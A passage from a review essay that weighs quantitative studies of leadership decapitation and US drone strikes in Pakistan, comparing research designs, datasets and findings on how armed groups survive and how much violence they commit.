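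Johnston's estimates for shorter and longer campaigns correspond to 15 government victories in 44 campaign-years with a hit, and one victory in 58 campaign-years with only misses. The finding on victory therefore depends on only about 16 cases. The government did not win in about two thirds of the campaign-years with a hit.

In some of the fifteen victories, the strike may have succeeded because the government was already about to win. A nearly beaten group has fewer guards and hiding places. The Sri Lankan army, for instance, killed the Tamil Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, in May 2009, when it had already taken almost all of the group's territory. Johnston's data end in 2003, so that war should not affect his estimates, but earlier wars could have ended the same way. Removing five of the fifteen victories from the data would still leave a difference of about 24 points. The result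 therefore holds up fairly well unless such cases are very common.

Johnston's findings on violence are much less stable. In the simplest comparison, a hit has no statistically significant effect on deaths or attacks, though his table shows a small increase in attacks and his text reports a small decrease. After adjusting for the region and the type of attempt, he estimates about 86% fewer deaths and 52% fewer attacks. Also adjusting for the previous year's attacks increases the estimated drop in attacks to 81%. Because the estimates depend so much on the choice of adjustments, they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Anouk Rigterink used the same kind of design to study drone strikes in Pakistan and found that attacks rose after a hit.

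Johnston found a large effect for killing leaders and almost none for capturing them. Yet two of his three examples of leader removal working are the captures of Guzmán in 1992 and of Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdish militant group PKK, in 1999. He may have found little effect for capture because he counts a victory only if it comes in the calendar year of the attempt, which makes a capture that ruins a group over several years look like a failure. Price followed groups for longer and detected no difference between killing and capturing leaders.

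### Jordan's reply and her larger dataset

Jordan praised both 2012 articles as among the most sophisticated work on the subject, then criticised their theory as well as their data.

Her main objection to Price is that his theory treats all terrorist groups as held together by belief and dependent on their leaders, so it cannot explain why some survive the loss of a leader and others do not. She also questions whether losing a leader caused the end of groups that lasted more than two years afterwards, since many other things could have finished off a group that collapses ten years later. Price had criticised her two-year limit for missing slow effects, comparing it to judging chemotherapy by its early side effects. Both concerns are valid, but Price still found an effect when he counted only the year of the loss or the two years after it, which partly answers her doubt.

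Jordan argues against Johnston that comparing hits with misses cannot show whether a policy of attacking leaders works, because researchers also need groups whose leaders nobody attacked. Johnston had included such groups in a second analysis of 932 campaign-years, most of them without an attempt. Compared with similar years in which no one tried, a hit raised the chance that the campaign ended by 28 percentage points, and a miss lowered it by 1 to 3 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Luck can decide whether an attempt hits or misses, but it does not decide whether anyone makes an attempt. Johnston therefore had to match the years on characteristics he could measure, such as national income, and he calls these results more speculative.

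Jordan also questions Johnston's finding that removing leaders worked at least as well in campaigns longer than ten years as in shorter ones. She and Price both found much weaker effects in groups more than twenty years old, and she suggests that Johnston would have found the same if he had divided the long campaigns further. But his long campaigns contain only 27 observations and five government victories, which is too few to divide further or to tell reliably whether removing leaders works better or worse against older groups.

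She also objects that Johnston counts only top leaders, while the United States was killing many lower-ranking people, and that his data end in 2003, which leaves out many later attempts.

Jordan's 2019 book fills both gaps. It covers 1,276 killings and arrests across 180 groups from 1970 to 2016. She finds that losing leaders has no statistically significant effect on how long groups survive, whereas she had earlier found that it made them last longer. Overall, it does not reduce their activity or the deaths they cause, and the most active groups carried out more attacks afterwards.

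| Study | Sample | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 data | 298 killings or arrests, 1945–2004 | Collapse of the group | Groups that never lost a leader | 53% collapsed, against 70% |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Time until the group ends | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | End of the campaign, victory, violence | Failed attempts | End up 27 points, victory up 32 |
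| Jordan, 2019 data | 1,276 killings or arrests, 1970–2016 | Group survival and attacks | Groups that did not lose leaders | No significant effect on survival |

The last two studies could both be right. Jordan's later cases average seven per group, and the loss of a deputy probably does less damage than the loss of the founder. Groups that survive also keep losing people, which adds more cases to her data. Colin Clarke, another of the reviewers, notes that al-Qaeda and its affiliates account for 288 of her cases, or more than a fifth. A government deciding whether to kill a particular leader would learn more from Price and Johnston. Jordan's 2019 data are a closer match for a campaign that targets people throughout a group's ranks for years, as the US drone programme did.

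Jordan and Price studied groups that attack civilians, while Johnston studied guerrillas, who may or may not do so. It is unclear whether this difference between terrorists and insurgents explains the rest of the disagreement. Megan Stewart, also in the 2021 reviews, argues that Jordan's resilient groups are resilient because of the same traits that make them insurgencies. If so, Johnston's guerrillas should have been the hardest to defeat by removing leaders, but he found the opposite. Jordan suggests that the top leader may be more important in an insurgency. Nobody has yet tested the two ideas on a single set of groups, using the same outcome measure for all of them.

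### When a group ends but the fighting does not

Price had a practical reason for studying survival, since attack counts are poor. In the Global Terrorism Database, the most widely used source, 36% of attacks have no known perpetrator. Jordan's book, which uses the same database, lists five attacks by al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch in 2006, but Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the movement published that year, over 90% of which claimed one or more attacks.

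Studies that measure group survival instead of counting attacks still need a rule for when a group has ended. Price treats a group as ended after two years without an attack, and dates its end to the last attack. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* describes a similar rule in Jordan's 2009 work, which counted removing a leader as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years. Like attack counts, both rules depend on knowing who carried out each attack, so a group that stops claiming its bombings can appear to have ended.

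The end of a group is also an imperfect proxy for what governments want, less violence or a settlement, because people can leave a group and keep fighting. The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria lost five leaders on Johnston's list between 1992 and 2002 and then faded away. By then many of its fighters had joined a breakaway group, which renamed itself al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb in 2007 and spread across the Sahara. In a dataset of groups, the original organisation's disappearance still counts as a success for the government.

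Mergers and name changes cause similar problems. When several Salvadoran guerrilla groups formed a joint front in 1980, Price counted the member groups as active for as long as the front lasted. This rule is sensible, but he could not apply it to fighters who switched groups individually. A researcher who mistook the new name of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch for a new organisation would have recorded the branch as ending four months after Zarqawi's death.

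Some groups end because they get what they want, or enough of it. The Salvadoran front stopped fighting when it signed a peace agreement and became a political party. Other wars end badly for the government that removed the leader. Russia killed the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, in April 1996, and by the end of August it had lost the Chechen capital and agreed to withdraw its troops. Johnston's separate measure of government victory does not count such a war as a success, but it stops at the end of the year, so it misses later reversals. Indonesia captured the East Timorese guerrilla leader Xanana Gusmão in 1992, and ten years later he became the first president of an independent East Timor.

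These errors may not cancel out. Removing a leader may make a group more likely to split, merge or change its name, in which case survival studies would exaggerate the benefit. Price's multiplier is good evidence that organisations are more likely to end after they lose a leader, but weaker evidence that their members stop fighting.

### Hamas and Hezbollah after the killings of 2024

Israel killed much of the leadership of two large armed movements in 2024. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, lost its military chief, Mohammed Deif, and its political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in July. Haniyeh's successor, Yahya Sinwar, died in October in a firefight with Israeli soldiers who did not at first recognize him. An air strike on Beirut in September killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the Lebanese Shia movement Hezbollah for 32 years, and another killed his expected successor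 a week later.

Hezbollah and Hamas both had the features that Jordan associates with resilience: a bureaucracy, a religious cause and a large base of support. Both were about forty years old, well past the age at which Price expects losing a leader to have little effect. Hezbollah named a new leader, Naim Qassem, within five weeks of Nasrallah's death. Hamas put a committee in charge. At the end of 2025 both organisations still existed and had weapons. Jordan and Price would each have predicted this, so it does not help to choose between them.

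Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, within a month of each other in 2004. Jordan's Combating Terrorism Center article says that targeting leaders may have made Hamas's attacks less deadly, but that the number of operations rose over time and public support for Hamas grew. Hamas won the Palestinian elections in 2006. An analyst could call the campaign a success by deaths per attack and a failure by the number of attacks or by the political result.

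The results for Hezbollah also depend on the measure. It accepted a ceasefire two months after Nasrallah's death, on terms he had rejected, and fired almost nothing at Israel over the following year. That was a large gain for Israelis who had fled their homes near the border. But the group still existed, and it refused to disarm throughout Lebanon even though the Lebanese government wanted it to. Israel kept striking it during the ceasefire and killed its military chief of staff in November 2025.

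Nobody can tell how much of this came from killing leaders. In the same few months, Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios, bombed its missile stores and invaded southern Lebanon. When the Assad government in Syria fell that December, Hezbollah lost its main supply route. In Gaza, the leaders died during a ground war that destroyed most of the territory. A ceasefire came three months after Sinwar's death and collapsed two months later, and another followed in October 2025. One could argue that Sinwar's death removed an obstacle to a deal, or that the killing of Haniyeh, who had taken part in the negotiations, delayed one.

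A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, as Hamas's survival shows that killing several top leaders in quick succession does not always end a group. A well-documented case can also show how a group changed after a leader's death, as Whiteside's account of Zarqawi does. But it cannot show what would have happened if the leader had lived, and researchers may draw opposite conclusions from even a well-studied case. Johnston writes that Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled Shining Path's bid for power. Jordan's book treats the removals of leaders before 1999 as ineffective and dates the group's significant decline to the arrest of a later leader that year. Johnston is considering whether the group could still take over Peru, while Jordan is considering how active it remained.

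The killing of Iran's supreme leader, a head of state, is even harder to compare with these results, because none of the samples includes governments.

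## Strikes that killed a leader compared with strikes that missed

US drones repeatedly fired at the same few militant leaders in Pakistan and usually missed. In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2021) used those misses to estimate how killing a leader changes a group's violence. She found that groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. Johnston had used failed attempts in earlier wars and concluded that attacks were more likely to fall after a leader was killed. Rigterink's widely known result depends heavily on how she counted attacks by al-Qaeda.

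### Why use misses

Like Johnston, Rigterink uses failed attempts to estimate what would have happened if the leader had lived, since survival may depend on chance, such as whether a man left the house ten minutes early. Rigterink took the idea from economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful and failed assassinations of national leaders.

The comparison is fair only if the chance of a hit is unrelated to whether the group's violence was already rising or falling. If officers attempted riskier strikes against groups whose attacks were rising, misses would tend to come just before months with more violence, and hits would look more effective than they were. Misses may also go unrecorded, particularly in a secret programme.

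Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* assumes that the timing of strikes is as good as random and cites Rigterink in support, but her evidence concerns only what happens once a drone fires.

In the misses Rigterink describes, the leader had not arrived or had already left, the strike only wounded him, or credible reports of his death turned out to be false. The cases based on false reports are the least comparable to hits, because her coding rules count a man as targeted if any source claimed the strike had killed him. Some of these "misses" may therefore be based on rumours about someone who was nowhere near the strike.

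### Forty-five strikes on recognized leaders

Nearly all US drone strikes in Pakistan hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), on the Afghan border. Rigterink examined 443 accounts of strikes between 2004 and 2015, collected by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In 137, the target was a named man whom the Bureau's reports called a leader. Stanford University's Mapping Militants Project, which profiles armed groups without relying on strike reports, identified the target as a leader in only 45. Rigterink suspects that strike reports inflate the rank of those killed, because US agencies have an incentive to do so, and her main analysis uses only these 45 strikes. Fifteen of them killed the targeted leader.

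Her appendix lists the leaders by name. Qari Hussain of the Pakistani Taliban, for example, survived five strikes before a sixth killed him. There were 31 misses, counting one strike that missed two men as two, and 24 of them were attempts on men whom drones later killed. Hits and misses therefore mostly involve the same people, which strengthens the comparison. But it also means that hits tend to come later, because any strikes that missed a man must have come before the one that killed him.

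To check whether luck really separated the two groups, Rigterink compared them on dozens of characteristics. These are some of the averages.

| | 30 misses | 15 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the strike | 2010.0 | 2012.3 |
| Target was ever the head of his group | 30% | 13% |
| Drone strikes on the group in the previous six months | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Drone strikes on the group in the next six months | 5.1 | 3.3 |
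| Pakistani military action against the group in the next six months | 37% | 13% |
| People killed, high estimate | 18.2 | 10.2 |
| Civilians killed, high estimate | 7.5 | 2.4 |

Only the difference in years is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 45 strikes a test can easily fail to detect a difference that matters, and several of the differences are large. Misses killed about three times as many civilians as hits. If civilian deaths provoke attacks, this would make hits look better than they are, so it cannot explain Rigterink's result. The lower pressure on groups after a hit is more troubling, because a group that faces fewer drone strikes and army operations may attack more for that reason alone. Rigterink controls for the number of drone strikes throughout. When she also controlled for Pakistani army operations, using data that end in March 2013, the estimated effect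 of a hit grew.

### More attacks in three months out of six

Attacks by these groups increased more than eightfold between 2004 and 2015. Because hits tended to come later than misses, a simple comparison would show more violence after hits even if killing leaders changed nothing. Rigterink therefore followed thirteen groups month by month, adjusting for each group's usual level of attacks and for changes common to all thirteen in the same month. She then compared the change in a group's attacks around a hit with the change around a miss.

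Attacks worldwide were 47.7% higher in the second month after a strike that killed a leader than after one that missed, 70.3% higher in the third and 52.5% higher in the sixth. After a miss, there were about seven attacks a month on average. The estimates for the other three months are also positive, between 10% and 23%, but too small to distinguish from chance. The average increase over all six months is 36%. The margins of error are wide, and the increase in the third month could be anywhere from about 17% to 148%.

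Two checks support the comparison between hits and misses. Attacks had followed similar paths in both sets of groups during the six months before the strike, and misses themselves had no detectable effect. The increase also does not seem to come from groups bringing planned attacks forward, since the next attack came only about 13 days sooner after a hit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

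Rigterink's result depends on how she groups attacks. She counts attacks by all of al-Qaeda's branches as al-Qaeda attacks, including 907 by the branch in Yemen and 637 by the one in Iraq. The core organization and the South Asian branch together carried out 44 of the 1,849 attacks, and when she counted only those 44, the effect disappeared. She writes that readers who reject her grouping may have to conclude that killing a leader does not change the number of attacks.

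Rigterink has reasons to treat al-Qaeda and its branches as one group. Leaders of several branches spent time in FATA, al-Qaeda's leaders there tried to direct the branches, and US officials hoped that killing them would weaken the whole network. But the branches were also fighting their own wars. Ahmad Farouq, deputy head of the South Asian branch, died in a drone strike in January 2015. That spring, Yemen fell into full-scale civil war and the Yemeni branch captured a port city. Rigterink's main analysis counts the Yemeni attacks among those that followed Farouq's death, and her monthly controls cannot remove the effect of a war that involved only one of her thirteen groups.

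One of her checks suggests that this matters. She replaced the monthly controls with a separate steady trend over time for each group. She calls the results very similar, but her table shows increases of about 22%, 34% and 22% in the three key months, roughly half the original size, and taken together the monthly effects are no longer statistically significant. She also split attacks by world region and controlled for what happened in each region each month. The estimates stayed positive but were too imprecise to be statistically significant, which she attributes to added noise.

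Rigterink also simulated what would happen if killing leaders had no effect but journalists reported attacks more fully after a hit. To produce at least one significant month almost every time, they would have to report every attack after a hit and only about 65% after a miss. That much bias seems unlikely. But the simulation also produced at least one significant month in about half of the trials when journalists reported 95% of attacks after a miss. One significant month would therefore be weak evidence of an effect. Three are stronger evidence, but when she shuffled the attack data at random within each group, only the third month's increase was significant at the 5% level.

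*Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, a review of the wider evidence, supports the more modest conclusion that strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders have not reduced its attacks worldwide. Rigterink's data support this conclusion more firmly than they support an increase in attacks.

### Four explanations for an increase

If attacks do rise, there are several possible reasons, and each predicts a different pattern of violence. Rigterink tested four.

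| Explanation | Why attacks would rise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost control | Fighters want more violence than their leader allowed | More unclaimed attacks, some splintering and infighting, larger effect in centralized groups | Claimed attacks and attacks on soldiers rose too |
| Lost capacity | The group switches from a few big attacks to many small ones | None | No clear fall in victims per attack, success rate or attacks on soldiers |
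| Signalling | The group wants to prove it can still fight | More claimed attacks and attacks on soldiers | No increase in attacks on Americans |
| Backlash | Civilian deaths bring in recruits | None | Attacks fell, if anything, after strikes that killed more civilians |

Rigterink favours the explanation that leaders lose control of their fighters. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which the leader (the principal) relies on fighters (his agents) who may want something different. He controls them by giving orders and punishing disobedience, but this requires messages and meetings that intelligence services can trace. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders under pressure therefore accept less control in return for more secrecy. A new leader has less control over the fighters to begin with, and his predecessor's death gives him a strong reason to stay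 hidden.

Weaker control over fighters leads to more violence only if they want more of it than their leader does. Leaders may see more clearly that killing civilians loses the group support, while fighters may gain loot or promotion from an attack. Rigterink cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, in which leaders were less inclined to violence than followers. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), however, the political scientist Max Abrahms makes an exception for the Islamic State. Its leaders encouraged indiscriminate violence, so killing them does not remove a restraint on fighters.

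Claimed and unclaimed attacks were both higher after strikes that killed a leader. Claimed attacks were 74% higher in the month of the strike and 93% higher in the third month after it. Unclaimed attacks were 55% higher in the third month and 68% higher in the sixth. A leader has a reason not to claim an attack he did not order and fears will hurt the group, but because claimed attacks were also higher, groups were not simply disowning more of what their members did.

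Rigterink also reports more attacks on civilian targets, as the control explanation predicts. This adds almost nothing to her main result, because her civilian category covers nearly every attack in the data (an average of 5.06 a month out of 5.07). A narrower category of private targets is more informative. Attacks on private targets rose by just under 50% in the third and sixth months, but attacks on military targets rose by about 70% in both.

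Splintering is hard to observe, so Rigterink treated the first recorded attack by a small affiliated group as a sign that the group had broken away. There were only 27 such attacks in twelve years. They became more likely in the third and fifth months after a strike killed a leader, but less likely in the first. She also found more infighting in the third month, but warns that infighting is rare and that groups whose leader was killed already differed from those whose leader survived in the month before the strike.

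The control explanation also predicts a larger effect in centralized groups, where a leader's death removes more control. The increase does come from the two groups that Rigterink classes as centralized, al-Qaeda (six of the fifteen hits) and the Taliban (one). The other three groups that lost leaders, with eight hits between them, show no consistent increase, and their attacks were about 40% lower in the fourth month. This pattern fits the control explanation, but it would also appear if the wars in Yemen and Iraq had produced the extra al-Qaeda attacks. The single Taliban hit killed Maulvi Nazir, a faction leader in Pakistan, in January 2013, so the following six months overlapped with the summer fighting season in Afghanistan.

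The increase was also concentrated outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Rigterink suggests that a new leader has the most trouble controlling distant fighters. That is plausible, but the pattern could also mean that the al-Qaeda leaders in FATA had little control over those fighters even before the strikes.

The evidence for lost capacity is weak in these tests but stronger in case studies. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, examined four killings of Taliban leaders and found that attacks became less skilful and less successful afterwards. The evidence for signalling is stronger than Rigterink's summary suggests. She counts timing against it because total attacks rose significantly only from the second month, but claimed attacks, which send a message, rose immediately. She acknowledges that revenge would produce much the same pattern. Neither signalling nor revenge would explain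 the unclaimed attacks.

Her test of backlash is the least conclusive. Strikes that killed more civilians were followed by fewer attacks, but violence was already on a different trend before those strikes, and she warns against concluding that civilian deaths reduce terrorism. New recruits may also take longer than six months to affect the number of attacks.

### From military to civilian targets

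Killing a leader could make a group more dangerous to civilians without changing its total number of attacks. Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, compared what militants attacked after successful and failed attempts on their leaders, in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In both settings, groups that lost a leader shifted from military towards civilian targets. Abrahms and Mierau considered several explanations and found the strongest evidence that the killings empower lower-level members who have fewer scruples about attacking civilians.

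*Explaining Terrorism* (Abrahms and Potter, 2015) similarly found that groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. It also traced how the Palestinian al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade turned to terrorism in the early 2000s when pressure on its leaders left junior members free to act on their own.

Rigterink builds on this research but criticizes the data on Pakistan. Abrahms and Mierau used a list from the New America Foundation, a think tank, that labels several separate organizations "Taliban" and records no failed strikes on leaders from 2012 to 2015. They therefore had to stop in 2011 and treat all the groups as one. This left them with a single series of attacks, and because hits became more common over time, they could not separate the effect of a hit from other changes over the same period. Their finding from the Israeli-Palestinian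 conflict does not depend on that list.

Rigterink's results only partly match those of Abrahms and Mierau, although she writes that hers echo theirs. Abrahms and Mierau describe a shift away from military targets, whereas in Rigterink's data attacks on military targets rose at least as much as attacks on private ones. Weaker leadership could explain both results, but only a shift away from military targets would mean that civilians made up a larger share of the targets.

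### Days instead of months, and two sides of the border

In *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, Jaeger and Siddique (2018) studied much shorter periods. They related attacks on each day from January 2007 to September 2011 to drone strikes in the preceding days, separating strikes that killed a militant leader from those that did not.

Any strike may cause fear or revenge, so if strikes that kill a leader and strikes that miss have similar effects, the leader's death made little difference. In a 2011 working paper covering the years to 2010, Jaeger and Siddique found that an attack in Pakistan was 17.8 percentage points less likely three days after a successful strike and 13 points less likely twelve days after an unsuccessful one. They concluded that the loss of a leader had little or no effect of its own.

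Their unsuccessful strikes include some that were never aimed at a leader, so they differ from Rigterink's misses. By their count, 14 of 118 strikes in 2010 killed a leader. Many of the other 104 presumably hit the ordinary fighters they were meant to hit. The study also estimated a separate effect for each of 21 days, and about one in twenty such estimates should look significant by chance alone, so the exact days deserve little weight.

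Attacks in Pakistan and Afghanistan responded differently to strikes. For all strikes combined, the working paper reports that an attack in Pakistan was 8.2 percentage points more likely five days after a strike and 8.9 points less likely after thirteen, while daily attacks in Afghanistan showed no significant response. When Jaeger and Siddique added up the same events by month, the effect in Pakistan disappeared, but strikes were associated with fewer attacks in Afghanistan. The 2018 article is more cautious than the working paper. It describes a stronger effect in Pakistan than in Afghanistan and explains the response to unsuccessful strikes as both revenge and deterrence, whereas the working paper stressed deterrence.

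Any verdict on the campaign depends a good deal on the country, because the Taliban and al-Qaeda carried out 1,196 recorded attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 158 in Pakistan.

Rigterink's results largely agree with Jaeger and Siddique's on Pakistan. She found no consistent change in attacks there after a strike that killed a leader compared with one that missed, and Jaeger and Siddique found that killing a leader added little to the effect of a strike. Their results differ mostly outside Pakistan.

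### What the comparison with misses leaves out

Jordan's objection to Johnston also applies here. Comparing hits with misses cancels out any effect of the threat of strikes, because groups face that threat whether a strike hits or misses. Suppose a group would carry out fifteen attacks a month if no drones flew. With drones overhead, its commanders stop meeting and it carries out seven. After a drone kills its leader, it carries out ten. The kill raised attacks by three a month, but the group still carries out five fewer than it would have without the campaign. Rigterink says that her results do not measure the overall effect of drones. Other researchers have studied the deterrent effect of drones overhead by comparing areas over time.

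An official who orders a strike also cannot choose whether it kills its target. In Rigterink's data, one strike in three did. If killing the target raises attacks by an average of 36% over six months and a miss changes nothing, firing would raise expected attacks by about 12%. The assumption that a miss changes nothing is the weaker part of this estimate, because officials choose when to strike.

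The effect also fades. Rigterink found no significant increase beyond the seventh month, and the average increase over fifteen months was 17%. She cannot rule out that repeated losses slowly destroy a group, as Price's survival figures suggest, after an initial burst of violence. In that case, a six-month study would detect the violence but miss the group's later decline.

These questions are hard to settle with only fifteen hits. Splitting the hits by group or by the leader's rank leaves a handful of deaths in each category. The United States stopped striking in Pakistan in 2018, so new strikes will not add data on this campaign.

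### Accurate reports of a leader's death

The deaths of leaders on Rigterink's main list are unusually well documented, so reports of them are likely to be correct. US officials and the group normally both confirm the death, and the group may publish a eulogy or funeral pictures. In *Do Targeted Killings Weaken Terrorist Groups?*, Boot describes the response in Washington as a ritual in which the president announces the death and lawmakers of both parties applaud.

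Confirmation that a leader was killed is only a measure of performance, because achieving the state's purpose depends on what his successor and fighters do next. The fighters may have lost a skilled planner or the person who was holding them back, and confirming the death does not show which.

The number of strikes that killed a leader depends on who counts as a leader. Jaeger and Siddique's data include 36 strikes that killed a militant leader between 2005 and 2010, more than twice as many as Rigterink's stricter list has for 2004 to 2015. A looser definition could therefore more than double the total with no change in what happened on the ground.

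Drone strikes killed two successive leaders of the Pakistani Taliban. Baitullah Mehsud died in August 2009, and recorded attacks by the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Pakistan fell from 290 that year to 158 in 2010. His death may not have caused the decline, because the Pakistani army also launched a large offensive against his group that autumn. His successor, Hakimullah Mehsud, was reportedly ready to join peace talks when a drone killed him in November 2013, so the strike may have removed a leader with whom Pakistan could have made a deal. The group then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply.

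## Drone and air campaigns measured by area and over time

Researchers measure the effect of a whole campaign, rather than of a leader's death, by comparing places, days or weeks with strikes to those without. Those who studied only Pakistan's tribal areas have mostly found that drone strikes reduced militant attacks, while several who studied the whole country have found that attacks rose. Differences in the area and period each team studied explain some of this disagreement, but researchers still disagree about the strikes' effect on the country's total number of attacks.

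### One district for one week

*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) examines the drone campaign week by week in each of the seven districts of FATA, known as agencies. The data run from January 2007 to September 2011 and cover 1,729 agency-weeks. For each one, Johnston and Sarbahi counted drone strikes, militant attacks on civilians and other non-combatants, the people those attacks killed or wounded, and attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often accuse of siding with the enemy. Their model controls for lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain, and for anything that affected all seven in the same week, such as heavy snow or a religious festival. This lets them test whether an agency had fewer attacks than usual in the weeks when drones struck it.

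An average agency suffered 0.88 attacks a week, but an estimated 0.68 in a week with a strike, a drop of nearly a quarter. Johnston and Sarbahi describe this as a fall of about five percentage points, but that figure is a change in attacks relative to population. The estimated number of people killed or wounded falls from 2.77 to 1.73. They say this probably overstates the effect because it assumes an extra strike every week, when even at the campaign's peak in 2010 an agency averaged one every three weeks. Attacks on elders also fell, though the evidence is weak. Strikes that killed a leader coincided with a further drop in attacks.

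Counting by the week does not remove reverse causality. If militants attack on Monday and a drone fires on Friday, the attack counts towards a week with a strike, even though it came before the strike. Saeed and Spagat write in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* that Pakistani intelligence has steered the CIA towards militants it knew had carried out attacks inside the country, which would make strikes look less useful than they were. Strikes could also look more useful than they were, because a group that is choosing a new leader may attack less and also holds more meetings, which makes it easier to hit.

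Johnston and Sarbahi argue that the exact week of a strike is largely a matter of chance. Clouds can hide a target, drones are scarce, some drones carry no missiles and need another aircraft to make the strike, and the officials who authorize strikes work office hours. These factors are plausible for a single strike, but Johnston and Sarbahi still advise caution about cause and effect.

They also found no reliable effect beyond the week of the strike. When they added strikes from the previous five weeks to the model, the estimates changed sign from week to week, and nearly all were too small to distinguish from zero. Militants may therefore have cancelled some attacks or merely postponed them.

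If the effect lasts only a week, sustaining it in one agency for a year would take about 52 strikes and avert about ten attacks. By New America's figures, US strikes in Pakistan killed between six and nine people per strike, while Johnston and Sarbahi's estimate amounts to about one fewer person killed or wounded by militants in the same agency that week. This leaves out anything the strikes prevented in Afghanistan or the United States. Johnston and Sarbahi conclude that the effect is tactical, not strategic, and that sustaining it may require continual pressure. Their findings are evidence that strikes serve the goal to "disrupt" in US strategy documents, but hardly evidence that they serve the goal to "defeat".

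### Attacks that fear prevented

Mir and Moore's *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019) measures the effect of the drone programme as a whole, because comparing weeks with and without a strike misses any fear that persists from week to week. Pakistan limited where the CIA could fly drones. Officials told Mir and Moore that Pervez Musharraf, the country's military ruler, had offered the agency a "flight box" over North Waziristan. This let them compare changes in violence between areas where drones could fly and areas where they could not.

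In the year before the programme, the area it would cover had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme reduced these monthly figures by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties, which is roughly half of the attacks and a larger share of the casualties. The strikes themselves did too little damage to explain a drop of that size. Fighters who expected a missile moved less, used their phones less and trusted each other less. Saeed and Spagat, citing a 2018 version of the study, attribute 75% of the drop to this anticipation of strikes.

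Mir describes the same process in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, based on his interviews and other material on al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Both groups lost bases and suffered desertions. Recruits were of limited use because any newcomer might be a spy for the drone programme. Mid-level members told him that they had been short of men rather than overwhelmed with angry volunteers. These are survivors' recollections, and they would not cover anyone whom the strikes drove to join another group in another city.

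Fear of strikes may explain why Mir and Moore's estimate is so much larger than Johnston and Sarbahi's. At 0.2 fewer attacks per strike, the roughly 264 strikes in Johnston and Sarbahi's data averted about 53 attacks in 57 months, or about one a month, compared with Mir and Moore's 9 to 13 a month. The two teams used different records of attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But if most of the effect came from the threat, neither the number of strikes nor the number of dead militants measures it, because a drone that circles for a month without firing adds nothing to either count.

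Mir and Moore's comparison also has weaknesses. The programme brought more surveillance and closer cooperation with Pakistani intelligence as well as missiles, and the Pakistani army fought large offensives in some districts but not others.

Fighters who relocate also distort comparisons between areas. Suppose the area open to drones and the area closed to them each have twenty attacks a month, and militants then shift five attacks from the first to the second. The open area now has fifteen and the closed area twenty-five. A researcher comparing the two would attribute a reduction of ten attacks a month to the drones, although the total is still forty.

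### Attacks that moved to the cities

Johnston and Sarbahi looked for this kind of displacement by drawing circles around the agencies that drones had struck, from 25 to 150 kilometres in steps of 25. If militants were moving their attacks to neighbouring areas, violence inside the circles should have risen. The estimated effect on attacks was negative out to 125 kilometres and close to zero at 150. The estimated effect on casualties was positive from 100 kilometres outwards, but chance could easily explain that.

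Most of Pakistan's people live outside the circles. Nearly all strikes fell in North and South Waziristan. Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, is about 170 kilometres from Peshawar, more than 400 from Lahore and more than 900 from Karachi. In a report for the Remote Control Project, Aslam describes militants relocating to Karachi, Punjab, Baluchistan and Kurram, another agency of FATA. The circles would have captured little of this movement beyond the relocation to Kurram.

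Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found an effect in cities that measuring only the area around each strike would have missed. After strikes that killed militants, attacks on civilians in urban areas increased, while attacks on government targets did not fall. They argue that drones push militants out of territory they know and into places where the state is stronger, so the militants attack civilians, who are easier targets. Strikes that killed civilians had no detectable effect on terrorism, so outrage over civilian deaths does not seem to have driven the increase.

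Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, suggests another motive for bombing cities. Most of these groups cannot reach the United States, but they can hurt Pakistan, whose government was helping to choose the targets of the strikes. The bombings put pressure on the government to stop helping, and show supporters that the group can still fight.

Attacks in the cities could rise because militants moved their attacks there or because they retaliated. Moving attacks leaves the national total unchanged, while retaliation raises it, so distinguishing the two requires a national count. The local figure alone can be badly misleading. For example, if drones cut attacks in Waziristan by ten a month and attacks in the cities rise by six, the country has four fewer attacks a month. If attacks in the cities rise by fifteen, it has five more. An official responsible only for Waziristan would report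 the same success in both cases.

### Wind as a lottery

*Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) covers the whole country and uses wind as an instrumental variable. Drones are light enough for wind to restrict their use, and a US military guide puts the crosswind limit for a typical drone at about 28 km/h.

The study covers 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016, with 420 drone strikes and an average of 2.85 terrorist attacks a day. In a simple comparison, attacks were neither more nor less common in the week after a strike. Because attacks might also influence when strikes happen, the study then used wind, which affects whether drones can fire and varies effectively at random from day to day, to isolate the effect of strikes on attacks.

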